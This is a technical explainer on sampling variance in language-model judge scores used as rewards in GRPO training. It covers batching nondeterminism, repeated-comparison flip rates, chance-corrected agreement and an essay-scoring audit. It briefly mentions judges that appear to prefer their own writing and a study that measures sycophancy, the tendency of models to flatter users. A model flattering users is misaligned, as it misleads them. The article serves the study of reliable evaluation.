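# Sampling variance of language-model judge scores used as rewards

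## How a judge's score becomes a reward, and where noise enters

Reinforcement learning is one of the main ways to improve a language model after its initial training on text. The model writes answers, a grader scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. When the task is arithmetic or programming, a few lines of code can do the grading. Essays and medical advice have no such check, so developers often have a second language model grade them. The model being trained is called the policy, and the model that grades it is called the judge. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, describes how this kind of training is moving from mathematics and code into medicine, science and open-ended writing, where it relies on judges and scoring rubrics.

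A judge can score the same answer 7 on one run and 8 on the next, with nothing changed. Training on the 8 pushes the policy toward that answer more strongly than training on the 7 would. How much harm this chance difference does depends on how the score is converted into an update.

### One training step

The usual algorithm for training models to reason is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), according to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025). *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it. The older method, proximal policy optimization, uses an extra network, about as large as the model being trained, to predict the reward on each question. GRPO instead samples several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

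A step begins with a prompt, from which the policy samples a group of answers, each of them a rollout. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question. The judge then grades every rollout, and each sampled grading is one judge call. (*DeepSeekMath* itself used a reward model, a network that outputs a number directly. A prompted judge writes text, and the training code reads the number out of it.) Next, GRPO turns each reward r into an advantage:

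advantage = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Finally, the update raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for answers with a negative one, roughly in proportion to the advantage. A clipping rule limits how far a single update can move the policy. The original method also penalizes drift from a reference model, though many implementations leave it out. Then the policy samples new rollouts and the cycle repeats.

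The update uses only the judge's numerical score, not its written comments, and only relative to the other scores in the group. A judge that adds two points to every score doesn't affect the update, because subtracting the group mean removes them. A group in which every answer gets the same reward gives no gradient. Gupta and Joshi note that such groups are common even with a correct grader, and that a GRPO variant called DAPO filters them out. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, skips the division by the standard deviation, which matters for noise.

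### Scoring one answer or comparing two

The simplest method is to show the judge one answer and ask for a number, say from 1 to 10, which can go straight into the formula above. The alternative is to show it two answers and ask which is better. A comparison yields a winner rather than a number, so the training code needs a rule for turning wins into rewards, such as the share of comparisons an answer wins against the rest of its group. Four answers make 6 pairs and 64 answers make 2,016, so comparing every pair in a large group takes many judge calls.

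A judge that scores single answers may change its score by a point between calls, while a judge that compares pairs either repeats its verdict or reverses it. Reversals should be most frequent when the two answers are close in quality. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, tested comparisons among more than two answers. They had judges pick the best of five responses 100 times, keeping the responses in the same order and changing only the random seed. In a preliminary test, agreement among three judges ranged from 0.17 to 1.00 depending on the seed.

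### Why the same answer gets different scores

Most of the variation comes from sampling. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it draws one. Suppose the probabilities for the score token are 60% for "7", 30% for "8" and 10% for "6". Repeated calls will return roughly that mix, with an average of about 7.2. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely tokens.

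Many judges also write some reasoning before the score, and the software samples that text too. One sample may mention a missing step in a proof that another omits, so the probabilities for the score differ between the two calls even before the software samples the score.

Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random draw, because the software always takes the most likely token, but some variation remains. Computers round the results of additions, so the order of adding can change a sum. On a standard machine, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He's September 2025 post for Thinking Machines Lab, showed that the same matrix multiplication, repeated on the same graphics processor, gives results identical to the last bit. The popular explanation that the processor's many cores finish, and so add,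 in an unpredictable order is therefore mostly wrong for language models.

His explanation is batching. A server processes many users' requests together, the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and the order in which low-level routines add numbers depends on the batch size. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) likewise explains that the computation is repeatable for a given batch, but that a user does not control which batch a request lands in. The resulting differences are tiny, but when two tokens are nearly tied for first place, a change in the last digit can swap them, and all the later text follows from the swapped token. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists judge workflows among the systems built on the false assumption that this cannot happen.

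Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". All 1,000 texts were identical when the model ran with routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, but such routines are slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job took 26 seconds with the default software and 42 seconds with the faster of two repeatable versions.

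Two gradings can differ in wording and both end in a 7, so eighty different texts need not produce eighty different scores. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured whether final answers were correct, which is closer to what a judge's user cares about. Across 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of up to 9% in a common 16-bit number format, and almost none in a 32-bit format. The competition has only 30 problems, so a few changed answers move that figure a lot. The effect is also intermittent. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), one fixed prompt was run in five different batch settings, and the output differed from the run-alone version in only one of them, starting at token 58. These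 tests measured ordinary answers rather than grades, so they show that a judge at temperature 0 can score the same text differently, but not how often this happens.

*Learning to Present* (2026), which trains a model to make slides, stores each judge score under a fingerprint of the content, so identical content always gets the same score. A fixed random seed has a similar effect if the serving conditions also stay the same. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty call the result "fixed randomness", because the recorded score is still a single draw and may be far from the judge's average. Fixing the score also does little for training, because a policy seldom writes the same long answer twice and each new answer gets its own single draw.

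### Quality, bias and noise

A single score splits into three parts:

score = quality + bias + noise

Quality is what the reward was meant to measure. The expected score is the average the judge would give an answer over unlimited calls with the same prompt and settings. Judge bias is the gap between the expected score and the quality, and judge noise is the variation of single calls around the expected score. By these definitions, averaging over unlimited calls removes the noise for every answer but doesn't change the bias.

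Suppose four answers have true qualities of 5, 6, 7 and 8. One judge is unbiased, and its noise has a standard deviation of 1 point. A second judge has the same noise level but always adds 2 points to the weakest answer, perhaps because that answer is long and confident. The table gives the advantages computed from perfect scores, from one possible set of the first judge's noisy scores, and from the second judge's expected scores. The standard deviations in the table use a divisor of four.

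| True quality | Advantage from perfect scores | One noisy set of scores | Advantage from the noisy set | Expected score with bias | Advantage from the biased scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1.34 | 6.2 | −0.38 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | −0.45 | 5.7 | −0.85 | 6 | −1.41 |
| 7 | +0.45 | 6.1 | −0.47 | 7 | 0 |
| 8 | +1.34 | 8.4 | +1.70 | 8 | +1.41 |

In the noisy set, the weakest answer scores higher than the next two, and training pushes the answer of quality 7 down when it should push it up. At this level of noise, if the noise follows a bell curve, two answers whose quality differs by one point come out in the wrong order about 24% of the time, and two that differ by two points about 8% of the time. The noise will be different on the next step.

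The second judge's error is the same at every step, so on average the weakest answer avoids its penalty and the answer of quality 6 receives the largest one. The error also changes the advantage of an answer that the judge scored correctly. The advantage of the 7 drops from +0.45 to 0 because the error raises the group's mean.

Suppose someone checks the second judge by having it grade the weakest answer 100 times. The scores will have a standard deviation of about 1, which reveals the noise, and their average will be within about 0.1 or 0.2 of 7. But 100 gradings of the answer whose true quality is 7 would look the same, so the scores alone can't show which 7 is inflated. Another thousand calls would only estimate the wrong value more precisely. Finding the bias requires information from outside the judge, such as an answer key or careful human grades.

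Reliability statistics also fail to detect a judge's consistent bias. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty use McDonald's omega, which estimates how much of the variation in repeated judgments reflects an underlying "true" judgment that the repetitions share. That shared judgment includes the judge's bias, and Schroeder and Wood-Doughty acknowledge that a reliable model can be consistently wrong.

### What the update does with each part

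In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) prove that for REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, zero-mean noise in the reward raises the variance of the unnormalized gradient, the direction in which the update moves the policy, but leaves its expected value unchanged. *ReDit* (2025), which adds noise to rewards on purpose, gives the extra variance from a single rollout as the variance of the noise times the average squared length of the gradient of the answer's log-probability. Doubling the noise's standard deviation therefore quadruples the extra variance. Averaging over more rollouts reduces this variance but doesn't remove bias, because Timor and colleagues show that a biased reward adds a fixed term to the gradient that stays the same however many rollouts are averaged.

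Subtracting a baseline does not change the result about noise. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) give the standard argument in *Back to Basics*. Their preferred baseline for each answer is the average reward of the other answers in its group. GRPO's mean also includes the answer's own reward, which only shrinks the expected gradient by a constant factor.

Dividing by the standard deviation shrinks real differences between answers, because noise inflates the divisor. In the example, the true scores have a variance of 1.25. Scoring each answer with one noisy call raises the variance within the group to 2.0 on average. The noise has a variance of 1, but subtracting the group's mean removes a quarter of it, so it adds only 0.75. The typical divisor rises from 1.12 to about 1.41, and a real one-point difference between two answers counts for roughly a fifth less in the update.

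Dividing by the group's standard deviation does more harm when the answers do not differ in quality. Suppose all four answers have quality 7. Perfect scores would give four advantages of zero. A noisy judge might return 7.6, 6.5, 7.1 and 6.8, and GRPO would scale the resulting advantages to the same standard deviation as any other group's, so the noise would change the policy about as much as real differences in quality would. A filter for identical rewards will not remove this group, because noise has made its rewards differ. Dr. GRPO omits the division, so noise still produces spurious advantages, but their size stays proportional to the noise.

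### Two meanings of "reward variance"

In the research literature, "reward variance" often refers to something other than judge noise. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define it as the variance of the reward across the different answers that a policy gives to one prompt. This variance is useful because a reward that barely separates the policy's likely answers provides little training signal. They prove a lower bound on the time needed to improve the policy, and the bound doubles when the average reward variance falls to an eighth of its previous value. They also warn in a footnote against confusing reward variance with the variance of gradient estimates.

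Ahmadian and colleagues use "reward variance" to mean the spread of rewards over a trained model's outputs, and they consider low variance desirable for applications such as safety, where one very bad answer can do serious harm. Both groups are describing differences between answers, whereas judge noise is variation in the score of one unchanged answer. The signal-to-noise ratio is the standard deviation between answers divided by the standard deviation of the judge noise. An estimate of reward variance from one judge call per answer includes both kinds of variation. The four noisy scores have an average variance of 2.0, of which differences between the answers account for 1.25.

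## Fifty repeats of the same comparison: how often judges reverse themselves

The direct way to measure judge noise is to grade the same answers many times. Yagubyan (2026) did this in *The Coin Flip Judge?* for 29 questions in 10 categories, including coding, mathematics, ethics and roleplay. Each question had two answers, one from GPT-4o-mini and one from the larger GPT-4o. The judges were two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini itself and the newer GPT-4.1-mini. Each judge compared each pair 50 times, naming a winner or a tie, and also scored each answer separately 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10. All 8,700 judge calls used the default temperature of 1.

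Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality. When scored separately, GPT-4o-mini's answers averaged 9.3 and GPT-4o's averaged 9.4. The experiment therefore probably overstates the noise in easier comparisons.

### The flip rate

The main measure is the share of calls that depart from the judge's most common verdict:

flip rate = 1 − (votes for the most common verdict / number of calls)

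If 40 of 50 calls favor one answer, 7 favor the other and 3 declare a tie, the flip rate is 20%. The two judges' average flip rate was 13.6%.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mean flip rate | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| Median flip rate | 4% | 6% |
| Highest flip rate | 46% | 56% |
| Questions above 20% | 8 of 29 | 8 of 29 |
| Mean flip rate at temperature 0 | 2.8% | 7.9% |

With only 29 questions, the 95% confidence interval for each judge's mean runs from about 8% to 20%.

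Yagubyan concludes that roughly one verdict in seven would change on a re-run, which is somewhat too low. The flip rate measures how often a call differs from the most common verdict, but a re-run changes the verdict whenever two calls differ from each other, and either call may be the one that departs from the most common verdict. At a flip rate of 20%, two calls disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. The same calculation for every question gives an average of about 18% for each judge, or between one in five and one in six.

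Few questions have a flip rate near the average. In the question-by-question results, GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on 11 questions and GPT-4.1-mini never did on 14, though the paper's summary table lists 8 and 10. At the other extreme, GPT-4.1-mini had a flip rate of 56% on a reasoning question. A rate above 50% is possible because a tie counts as a third outcome. On that question, "tie" was the most common verdict, with 22 of 50 votes, and the other 28 were split between the two answers.

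Average flip rates on coding questions were 39% for GPT-4o-mini and 22% for GPT-4.1-mini, while rates on knowledge and roleplay questions were below 5% for both. With only two to four questions per category, the differences between categories are not statistically significant. The unstable questions also depend on the judge, so a developer can't assume that prompts that are noisy for one judge will be noisy for another. Each judge had flip rates above 20% on eight questions, but only two of those questions were the same for both judges, about as many as expected by chance. On one mathematics question, GPT-4o-mini gave its most common verdict in 27 of 50 repeats, while GPT-4.1-mini gave the same verdict every time.

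### The order of the answers

Some of these reversals may come from the order of the answers rather than from sampling, because Yagubyan shuffled the order between calls. A judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly predictable, but each answer would win about half the calls, and the flip rate would be close to 50%. The 13.6% therefore combines judge noise, meaning variation on an unchanged prompt, with the effect of changing the order.

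Yagubyan also reports that GPT-4o-mini prefers the first position, because "Response A" won the majority of votes on 21 of 29 questions (72%, p = 0.024). For GPT-4.1-mini the count was 17 (59%), which could easily be chance. These counts are weak evidence about position, since Response A was always GPT-4o-mini's answer and the judge saw the two answers in random order. If the votes had been recorded by position, a judge that firmly preferred one answer would have had a flip rate near 50%, yet many questions had a flip rate of zero. The votes were therefore probably recorded by answer, and the 72% may mean that GPT-4o-mini prefers its own writing or that its answers were better. Yagubyan acknowledges self-preference as a possible explanation.

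A cleaner test is to show the judge every pair in both orders. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) did this for 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions with human verdicts on pairs of chatbot answers, and measured how far the first position's share of wins was from 50%. The gap was 4.7 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and 5.0 for GPT-4.1-mini, much smaller than 72% would suggest. Across all judges, it ranged from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Order can still matter when the gap is small, because pairs where the first position helps can cancel out pairs where it hurts.

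Shuffling the order of the two responses during training turns a position preference from bias into noise, which averaging can reduce. Grading each pair in both orders cancels a consistent preference but doubles the number of calls.

### Close scores, definite winners

When the judges scored the answers separately, the two answers' mean scores differed by an average of only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan calls it a paradox that the judges keep choosing winners between answers they score nearly the same. He argues that comparisons exaggerate differences that barely exist.

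The statistical evidence for that argument is weak. Yagubyan compared the scores of Response A and Response B across all the questions together and found no significant difference. A judge that firmly preferred A on half the questions and B on the other half would give the same result. On a single question, the noise in one score has a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so the difference between two 50-call averages has a standard error of about 0.12. A gap of 0.36 is three times that, so at least some of the small gaps probably reflect a stable preference. Both answers also scored close to 10, which left the judges little room to express a difference.

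For answers this close, direct comparisons may be more consistent than separate scores, though not necessarily more accurate. If the judge scores each answer once, the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.85 points. Assuming the noise is normally distributed, a gap of 0.36 in expected scores would be reversed about a third of the time, compared with a flip rate of about 14% for direct comparisons. This estimate is rough because it applies the average gap to every question.

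### What remains at temperature 0

Yagubyan repeated the comparisons at temperature 0, with 10 calls per question. The average flip rate fell by 79% for GPT-4o-mini but by only 43%, to 7.9%, for GPT-4.1-mini. All of GPT-4.1-mini's remaining reversals came from 7 questions, so the flip rate on those questions averaged about 33%. It reached 50% on one of them.

Yagubyan attributes this remainder to batching and rounding on the provider's servers. If the order of the answers was still random, a position preference would explain it equally well, because a fully repeatable judge whose choice depends on the order would reverse itself in about half the calls. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, separated the two causes in a pilot study at temperature 0 by re-running comparisons with the order held fixed. One judge still had a flip rate of 2.86% with the answers in one order and 2.89%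 with them in the opposite order.

In the main experiment of Ayyagari's study, newer judges made every comparison ten times. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a flip rate of 0.13% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 reversed 5% to 10% of its verdicts. A newer or larger judge is therefore not necessarily more consistent. On the items where Gemini ever changed its verdict, its flip rate was about 40%, which implies that all its reversals came from roughly one item in eight.

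Scores also vary at temperature 0 when a judge scores each answer separately. In *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini grade the same answers ten times with a fixed seed. On narrow criteria, such as whether a source text supports an answer, its scores had a standard deviation of 0.043 to 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, or slightly less than half a point on a scale from 1 to 10. Claude Haiku 4.5 was again more consistent, and in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), 94% of its scores were identical in three runs at temperature 0.

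### How many calls make a stable majority

To find out how many calls a stable verdict requires, Yagubyan drew K of the 50 recorded verdicts at random, 500 times for each K, and checked how often their majority matched the majority of all 50. A single call matched 86.6% of the time. Agreement reached 90% with three calls, 95% with 11 and 97% with 20.

The stable questions raise these averages. On the 14 questions with a flip rate below 10%, averaged over the two judges, 3 calls are enough for a 95% match. On the other 15 questions, 15 calls are needed for a 90% match, and even 50 calls do not reach 95%. (The paper's abstract gives 15 calls as the requirement for 95% on high-variance questions, but the detailed results contradict it.)

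A standard calculation shows why extra calls help so little on the hardest questions. The table gives the chance that a majority of K calls matches the verdict the judge would give most often over unlimited calls, assuming independent calls and no ties.

| Flip rate | 1 call | 3 calls | 11 calls | 51 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 97% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 20% | 80% | 90% | 99% | over 99% |
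| 30% | 70% | 78% | 92% | over 99% |
| 40% | 60% | 65% | 75% | 93% |
| 46% | 54% | 56% | 61% | 72% |

At GPT-4o-mini's highest flip rate, 46%, a majority vote over 51 calls would still pick the judge's less-favored answer more than a quarter of the time. If the near-even split correctly reflects the answers' quality, this error matters little, because the two answers are almost equally good. A reward based on the share of votes would give them about 0.54 and 0.46, whereas a reward based on the majority would give one of them a full win.

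### Agreement corrected for chance

*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) used fewer repeats but many more items. It ran three open-weight judges three times on each item at a temperature of 0.6. In early experiments, using up to ten runs made no significant difference to the results. On SummaC, the judges decided whether a summary was factually consistent with its source. On SummEval, they gave scores from 1 to 5 on four criteria. On MT-Bench, they compared two chatbot conversations and could declare a tie.

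Their measure is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the average distance between scores the judge gave the same item on different runs. Expected disagreement is the average distance between two scores drawn at random from the scores for all items. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means two gradings of the same item agree no better than chance. Researchers commonly treat 0.8 as the threshold for good agreement. For yes-or-no labels, the distance is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. For ordered scores, the distance grows with the gap between them, so on MT-Bench a switch from one winner to the other counts for more than a switch from a winner to a tie.

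Because alpha corrects for chance, the same raw agreement can give very different alphas. Suppose a judge calls half of all summaries consistent, and two runs give the same label to 80% of the summaries. Two random labels would disagree half the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6. If the judge instead calls 90% of summaries consistent, two random labels would disagree only 18% of the time, and the same 80% agreement gives an alpha of 1 − 0.2/0.18, or about −0.11.

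| Judge | Alpha on SummaC | Alpha on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.326 | 0.265 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.628 | 0.507 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.788 | 0.563 |

Qwen3-32B, the most consistent judge, gave the same MT-Bench verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. The flip rates from Yagubyan's experiment imply that three calls would all agree about 73% of the time. Qwen3-32B was less consistent by this measure, despite its lower temperature, though the questions were different. Adding worked examples to the prompt, or asking the judge to reason step by step, did not raise alpha on SummaC for any of the three models.

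Haldar and Hockenmaier also compared the SummaC labels with human labels. Averaged over the two classes, Qwen3-32B's accuracy was 79.4% for a single run and 80.6% for the majority of three runs. Taking the majority also raised Llama 3.1's accuracy from 59.1% to 61.4% and DeepSeek's from 69.8% to 72.3%. With random sampling turned off, accuracy was 79.2% for Qwen, 58.4% for Llama and 69.3% for DeepSeek. Each drop from the single-run accuracy is no larger than the standard deviation between ordinary runs. They conclude that turning off sampling hurts performance, but it is safer to conclude that a judge without sampling is repeatable and about as accurate as one random run, and that voting gains a little accuracy.

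### Why agreement depends on the task

One cause of reversals is that the answers are close in quality. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty had judges choose the best of five answers to questions from two benchmarks. Typically, all five answers were correct on the easier benchmark, SQuAD, and none were on the harder one, BIG-Bench Hard. Every judge was less reliable on SQuAD at every temperature above 0, which Schroeder and Wood-Doughty attribute to the difficulty of choosing among several correct answers.

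Reliability also depends on how clear the criterion is. When Schroeder and Wood-Doughty gave the judges a reference answer and asked only whether a response was correct, reliability rose to about 0.99. SummaC also has two labels, but its alphas range from 0.33 to 0.79, so a yes-or-no format is not enough by itself. A SummaC judge must search a whole article for contradictions instead of matching a response to a short reference answer.

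On SummEval, DeepSeek and Qwen agreed well with themselves on coherence and factual consistency, but very poorly on fluency. "Fluent" may be a vaguer standard than "factually consistent". Most of the summaries may also have been about equally fluent, which would leave little real variation to detect and make expected disagreement small.

Low alpha can therefore come from the items as well as from the judge. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) shows this for KR-20, a related statistic for yes-or-no items. In one case, a scorer that made no errors would have received the same mediocre KR-20 as the judge, 0.52, because the set of answers largely determined the value. For a similar reason, alphas from different benchmarks are not directly comparable.

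### From repeat tests to rewards

Alpha compares a judge's noise with the differences among all items in a benchmark, and those items come from many prompts and source texts. Under GRPO, the policy learns only from differences among answers to the same prompt, which may be much smaller. A judge with an alpha of 0.8 on a varied benchmark could therefore have a low signal-to-noise ratio within each group of answers. Flip rates are closer to what a developer needs because each is measured on two answers to the same question, but they don't measure how large the differences between answers are.

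Benchmark averages can also look stable even when individual verdicts change between runs. Llama 3.1's accuracy on SummaC varied by only about 2 percentage points between runs, although its alpha was 0.33. Ayyagari likewise found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's reversals never changed which models were at the top of its rankings. Noise can average out in training too, but repeatedly judging fixed answers cannot show how many rollouts and steps that takes.

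A policy's rollouts change during training, unlike the fixed answers in these tests. As training removes obvious mistakes, the answers may become more alike, and the judge would then face more of the close comparisons on which it reverses itself. Yagubyan's closely matched pairs may therefore resemble a group of rollouts from late in training better than a typical benchmark does. The judges tested are less representative, since GPT-4o-mini dates from July 2024 and GPT-4.1-mini from April 2025. Reversal rates among newer models range from 0.13% to nearly 10%, so a developer has to measure the rate for the particular judge in use.

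Repeat tests measure how often a judge agrees with its own usual verdict, not whether that verdict is correct. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had test-retest reliability of at least 0.95 but also the two strongest position preferences among the judges tested. Yagubyan found that rewording the prompt or changing the judge model often changed the majority verdict, an error that repeating one prompt with one judge cannot reveal.

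GPT-4o-mini's verdicts can be consistent without being accurate. In Yagubyan's test at temperature 0, only 2.8% of its verdicts differed from its majority verdict on the same comparison. At the same temperature, Norman and colleagues found that it chose the correct answer 67.6% of the time on JudgeBench, a set of 350 items with objectively correct labels, where guessing between two answers would score about 50%. The two tests use different items and JudgeBench is harder, so it would be wrong to subtract one error rate from the other.

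## An audit of essay scoring: stable scores that are wrong

Comparing a judge's consistency with its accuracy requires texts that people have also graded. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) audits 12 judges on 2,377 human-graded student essays, using methods developed for human exam graders. Sunkavalli pre-registered the audit, fixing the hypotheses and the rules for deciding them before collecting the data.

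### The essays and the judges

The main set is 977 Portuguese practice essays for the ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. ENEM graders score five skills from 0 to 200 in steps of 40, so the total runs from 0 to 1,000. The essays cover eight topics, and each has one human score from an online correction service. The other 1,400 essays are in English and come from ASAP, a 2012 competition in automated essay scoring. They belong to four assignments, each with its own scale. Two trained raters scored every ASAP essay independently, and the typical difference between their scores is the human benchmark.

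The judges were six Claude models, three Amazon Nova models, two Llama models and Qwen3-32B. Each scored every essay three times with the same instructions at a temperature of 0.7. A limit of 100 tokens per response left no room for reasoning before the score. One Claude model became unavailable partway through, so 11 judges scored the English essays. The audit took about 110,000 judge calls and cost roughly $460.

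### Dividing the variance

The scores in such a table differ because some essays are better, some judges are harsher, and the same judge varies from call to call. Generalizability theory is a method for estimating how much each source contributes to the variance. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) describes its two stages. The first measures the sources of variance, and the second uses those measurements to predict how reliable another design would be, such as one with more gradings.

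What the method can separate depends on the data. With one judge and one prompt, as *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* explains, the judge's errors merge with the differences among the answers, and no statistic can pull them apart. Song and colleagues had nine raters, two of them human, but no repeated gradings, so noise and each rater's lasting opinion of a particular essay fell into the same leftover term. Sunkavalli had many judges and repeated gradings, which allows the following steps for the ENEM essays:

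1. Take the three scores that one judge gave one essay and compute their variance. The average over all 11,724 combinations of judge and essay is the judge noise.
2. Average those three scores, then subtract the judge's usual level and the essay's average across judges. The remainder shows how much more or less this judge likes this essay than the other judges do. An average of three scores still contains a third of the noise variance, so subtract that third.
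3. Compute the variance of the judges' overall averages. This is severity, a judge's tendency to score everything high or low.
4. Compute the variance of the essays' averages across all judges, among essays on the same topic.

Steps 3 and 4 need small corrections of the same kind as step 2. Two minor components cover differences between topics.

| Source | Variance | Standard deviation (points out of 1,000) | Share of total |
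|---|---|---|---|
| Essay, within a topic | 13,716 | 117 | 56.7% |
| Judge severity | 4,048 | 64 | 16.7% |
| Judge's own opinion of an essay | 3,471 | 59 | 14.3% |
| Judge noise | 1,877 | 43 | 7.8% |
| Topic | 836 | 29 | 3.5% |
| Judge's own opinion of a topic | 245 | 16 | 1.0% |

Sunkavalli labels the topic component "prompt", meaning the students' assignment. The judges' instructions didn't change in this part of the audit, so the table has no component for the wording of the grading prompt.

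Differences in how harshly the judges score overall and in how they rate particular essays together account for four times as much variance as noise. Llama 3.3 70B scored essays 30 points above the human score on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below it. Correlation with human scores doesn't measure these offsets, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation. All 12 judges had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56.

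GRPO also removes a constant offset, but it doesn't remove a judge's bias for or against a particular essay, or severity that changes with essay quality. On two of the four ASAP assignments, all 11 judges were harsher toward strong essays than toward weak ones, so their scores understate the real differences between answers.

### A reliability coefficient for k repeats

Averaging k independent scores divides the variance of their noise by k. Sunkavalli uses this to predict how reproducible a judge's average score would be:

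φ(k) = essay variance / (essay variance + judge noise variance / k)

At the panel's average noise level, φ(1), the coefficient for one call, is 13,716 / (13,716 + 1,877), or 0.88, and φ(3), for the average of three calls, is 0.96. A judge reaches 0.80 with one call if the standard deviation of its noise is at most about 59 points, half that of the essays. Noise variance differs between judges by a factor of about six, so Sunkavalli computes the coefficient for each judge separately. Nine judges reach 0.80 with one call, and the three Nova models need two.

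The formula leaves out severity and the judge's own opinion of each essay, so it predicts only whether the same judge would give similar scores again. For a reward that compares answers, the judge's own opinions also count as error. Adding their variance to the denominator lowers the coefficient to 0.72 for one call, and unlimited calls to the same judge would raise it only to 0.80. For an absolute use, such as a pass mark, severity counts as error too, and the coefficient is 0.59 for one call and at most 0.64 with more calls. Even these figures depend on taking the average opinion of 12 language models as the truth.

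### How far the scores are from human scores

The pre-registered test of accuracy compared the judges' root-mean-square error with the root-mean-square difference between the two trained raters.

| ASAP assignment | Best judge's error | Difference between the two raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Set 2 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Set 7 | 3.54 | 1.88 |
| Set 8 | 2.63 | 2.74 |

The best judge beat the human benchmark only on set 8, where Qwen3-32B won narrowly. The pre-registration did not specify how many assignments a judge needed to win. Sunkavalli discloses this and counts the hypothesis as unsupported.

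On ENEM, the judges' error averaged 191 points when each score was the mean of three calls. The variance table implies an average error of about 194 points with a single call and about 189 with unlimited calls. As Sunkavalli notes, repeating the calls makes a biased estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. Shifting each judge's scores by a constant, estimated from 100 human-graded essays, cut the average error to 160 points.

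The remaining 160 points of error matter more for training with GRPO. The shifted judges did only slightly better than giving every essay the average human score, which would produce an error of about 180 points. Some of the error comes from the human scores, since each ENEM essay has only one. On ASAP, the best judges' correlations with a trained rater ranged from 0.51 to 0.69 across the four assignments, compared with 0.62 to 0.77 for the other human rater.

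### What temperature 0 changes

Sunkavalli also had 11 judges score 125 ENEM essays three times each at temperature 0. Depending on the judge, the chosen temperature of 0.7 accounted for between 38% and 100% of the noise variance. At temperature 0, one judge gave each essay the same score all three times, but for the judge at 38%, the standard deviation of the noise fell by only about a fifth. The audit doesn't identify the cause of the remaining variation, but batching on the provider's servers is a plausible one.

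*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports a steeper effect of temperature on score variation for a judge of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user. The judge scored 30 responses five times at each temperature. The average standard deviation was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0. The average scores ranked the responses equally well at all three temperatures, correlating at about 0.88 with the intended level of sycophancy. The responses were easy to rank because they came from only three widely spaced levels.

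Temperature hardly affected how severely judges scored in the essay audit. No judge's average score moved by more than 9 points out of 1,000 between temperatures 0 and 0.7, whereas replacing a judge with a newer version moved the average by 19 to 133 points. A judge that scores essays 189 points too low at temperature 0.7 will therefore still score them about 180 to 198 points too low at temperature 0, though its scores will vary less when it scores the same essay again.

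Temperature 0 also discards information about individual answers. Suppose a judge's most likely score for one answer is 7 and its average is 7.2, while a second answer gets a 7 with probability 45% and an 8 with probability 55%, for an average of 7.55. At temperature 0 the first answer always gets a 7 and the second always gets an 8, so a gap of 0.35 becomes a gap of 1. A third answer with those probabilities reversed averages 7.45 but always gets a 7, the same as the first. Across many essays, these rounding errors can roughly cancel, which would explain why severity barely moves. For a single answer, the error is the same on every call, so repeating the call can't remove it. If the judge reasons before scoring, temperature 0 similarly limits it to one line of reasoning.

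*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) compared how well a judge's score at temperature 0 and combinations of five sampled scores correlate with human ratings.

| Judge | Temperature 0 | Majority of five | Mean of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.635 | 0.647 | 0.666 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.593 | 0.625 | 0.641 |

The mean does best, probably because it can express a fraction such as 4.5 where a majority vote must choose 4 or 5.

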